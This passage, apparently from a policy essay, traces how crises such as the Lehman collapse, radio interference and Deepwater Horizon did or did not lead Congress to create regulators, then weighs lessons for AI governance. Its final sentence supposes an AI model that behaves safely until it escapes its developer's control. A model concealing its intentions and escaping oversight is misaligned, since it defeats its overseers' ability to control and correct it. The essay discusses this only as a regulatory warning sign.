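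A severe crisis can overcome these obstacles, though sometimes barely. The Dodd–Frank Act, which created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, became law 674 days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. It passed the Senate by 60 votes to 39, so the loss of one supporter would have stopped it. In 2018 Congress loosened the act so that banks automatically faced stricter oversight at $250 billion in assets instead of $50 billion. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank had backed the change, and both failed in 2023.

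Two studies cited by Gould and Van Loo suggest that crises influence financial legislation, but not uniformly. Roberta Romano found that laws passed after crises contained significantly more regulation than other financial laws, but that the effect varied from crisis to crisis. Peter Conti-Brown and Michael Ohlrogge found that the pattern fitted securities laws better than banking laws.

### An agency without a disaster

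Congress created the Federal Radio Commission because a court took away the government's powers over radio. A 1912 law required the Secretary of Commerce to license radio stations. As broadcasting grew in the 1920s, Secretary Herbert Hoover also assigned wavelengths and hours, and he held four national conferences at which broadcasters asked for clearer rules. Representative Wallace White of Maine introduced several bills, but Congress did not pass them.

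In April 1926 a federal judge ruled that Hoover could not punish the Zenith company for using a wavelength he had not assigned to it. In July the Justice Department agreed that he had no such power, and Hoover stopped trying to control the airwaves. Over the next seven months almost 200 new stations started broadcasting, and others changed wavelengths or raised their power. The Supreme Court later wrote that, with everybody on the air, "nobody could be heard."

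President Coolidge signed the Radio Act in February 1927, 313 days after the ruling. The House had wanted to leave most of the work to the Secretary of Commerce, and the Senate had wanted an independent commission. They compromised by giving a five-member commission the main licensing power for one year. Congress kept extending the arrangement until 1934, when it replaced the commission with the Federal Communications Commission.

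The harm was immediate, though nobody died, and it affected established broadcasters as well as their listeners. The broadcasters wanted a regulator because they could not solve the problem themselves. No single catastrophe forced Congress to create the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the NRC or CISA either.

### A disaster without a new statute

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. Oil poured from the well for 87 days, and television stations showed live video of the leak. The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, leased the seabed, collected the royalties and enforced the safety rules, which gave it a conflict of interest much like the Atomic Energy Commission's.

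On May 19, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the service split into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue. He acted 29 days after the explosion, faster than Congress did in any case in the first table. He could do this because an earlier secretary had created the service by order in 1982, and the department already had the necessary powers.

In July the House voted 209 to 193 for a bill that would have written the division into law, but the Senate never took it up. A presidential commission recommended a more independent safety agency in January 2011, but Congress did not create one. In 2012 it passed a law sending most of the resulting water pollution fines to the Gulf region, which supports Gould and Van Loo's point that spending is easier than regulation. Salazar's order may also have made a statute seem less urgent.

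The explosion had most of the expected features of a focusing event, including deaths, pictures and a regulator with an obvious conflict of interest. Three Mile Island, the Challenger accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes also led to changes at existing agencies rather than new ones. Counting only the disasters that were followed by a new agency therefore overstates the effect of disasters on agency creation.

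### Rival explanations

A drafted bill or plan, which hearings and study commissions can supply, helps Congress act before attention fades. Judge and Awrey, in *The Administrative State, Financial Regulation, and the Case for Commissions*, credit the National Monetary Commission with laying the groundwork for the Federal Reserve, and the Pecora hearings of the 1930s with building support for new laws on Wall Street. But a draft is not enough. Senator Gillibrand had a complete bill for a data protection agency, and the Deepwater Horizon bill passed one house, but neither became law.

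Having a sponsor with a suitable committee distinguishes the successful proposals from the failed ones better than a crisis does. Most backers of a digital regulator lacked such a committee. The two explanations overlap, however, because the Senate created McMahon's committee after Hiroshima and Johnson's after Sputnik, so the crises helped give both sponsors their positions. A committee's support may also not be enough, as with the 2022 privacy bill.

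Industries sometimes want a regulator because they prefer uniform rules to confusion or unfair competition. This explains the radio commission and the first aviation law in 1926, and partly explains the aviation law of 1938. It does not explain the drug laws, which manufacturers fought. Industries can also support a regulator for other reasons, as when utilities backed the NRC in 1974 because they hoped for faster licenses.

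Presidents also create or accept agencies when they expect to gain from them, as Nixon did with the EPA and George W. Bush did with the Department of Homeland Security. Congress did not override a veto to create any agency in the table. But several presidents at first opposed the agency or preferred a different design, so a president's early position is a poor predictor of the outcome.

The four explanations work together, and eleven cases are too few to measure their separate effects. The event most often determines the timing, and occasionally it also changes the law's content, as Elixir Sulfanilamide did. The failed attempts usually lacked someone with the power to advance the bill.

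### How far the comparison with AI goes

Several of these conditions exist for AI. Members of Congress have drafted detailed bills, and OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face gave them an incident to cite. By December 5, 2026, 142 days had passed since Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. That is longer than the 1962 drug law took but less than half as long as Congress and Eisenhower took to create NASA, so it is not yet unusual that no law has passed.

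Howell and Lewis note, as does Kelly, that new agencies rarely start from nothing. CAISI could serve as the core of a regulator, but that regulator would inherit much less than NASA or the Federal Aviation Agency did.

The kind of harm also affects which existing regulators are useful comparisons for AI. Air crashes and unsafe products recur, so officials can count deaths and see whether a rule reduces them. Gould and Van Loo compare financial crises with rare catastrophes, including those that new technologies might cause. The worst predicted harms from AI would be rare catastrophes too, so bank regulation or reactor safety is a closer comparison than the FDA. Everyday harms from AI, such as fraud, are more like those from consumer products, and a regulator designed for one kind of harm might handle the other badly.

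*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works often note that AI is software, which is harder to monitor than uranium, and that it is changing much faster than nuclear technology did. Private companies lead AI development, whereas the government controlled nuclear technology from the start. There is also no agreement about AI's dangers comparable to the agreement about nuclear dangers that followed Hiroshima. Birkland similarly attributes the limited effect of Three Mile Island to the two sides having already formed their views.

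Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful despite these differences, because learning why a policy that worked for reactors would fail for AI can improve the design of a new policy. The works on domestic safety rules are fairly optimistic about adapting audits, liability and incident reporting. Hatz also notes that scholars first drew on the 1940s and later on mature nuclear regulation, and suggests that the most relevant comparison might change faster than researchers can study it.

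Historical cases have a more basic limit as evidence, which some of the scholars Hatz reviewed acknowledge. Each case happened once, so nobody can observe whether Congress would have created the Federal Aviation Agency in 1958 without the midair collisions. The cases also aren't independent, because lawmakers copy and react to earlier agencies. Congress has changed too. It passed the Federal Aviation Act by voice vote in both chambers, which would be hard to imagine for a bill that gave a new agency power over AI companies.

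Gould and Van Loo propose that Congress depend less on disasters by passing laws whose stricter provisions take effect automatically when a measurable condition occurs. Members who disagree about how AI will affect employment, for example, might still agree on what should happen if the unemployment rate passed a set level. This works only if lawmakers can identify the warning sign in advance, which is easier for unemployment than for a model that behaves safely until it escapes its developer's control.
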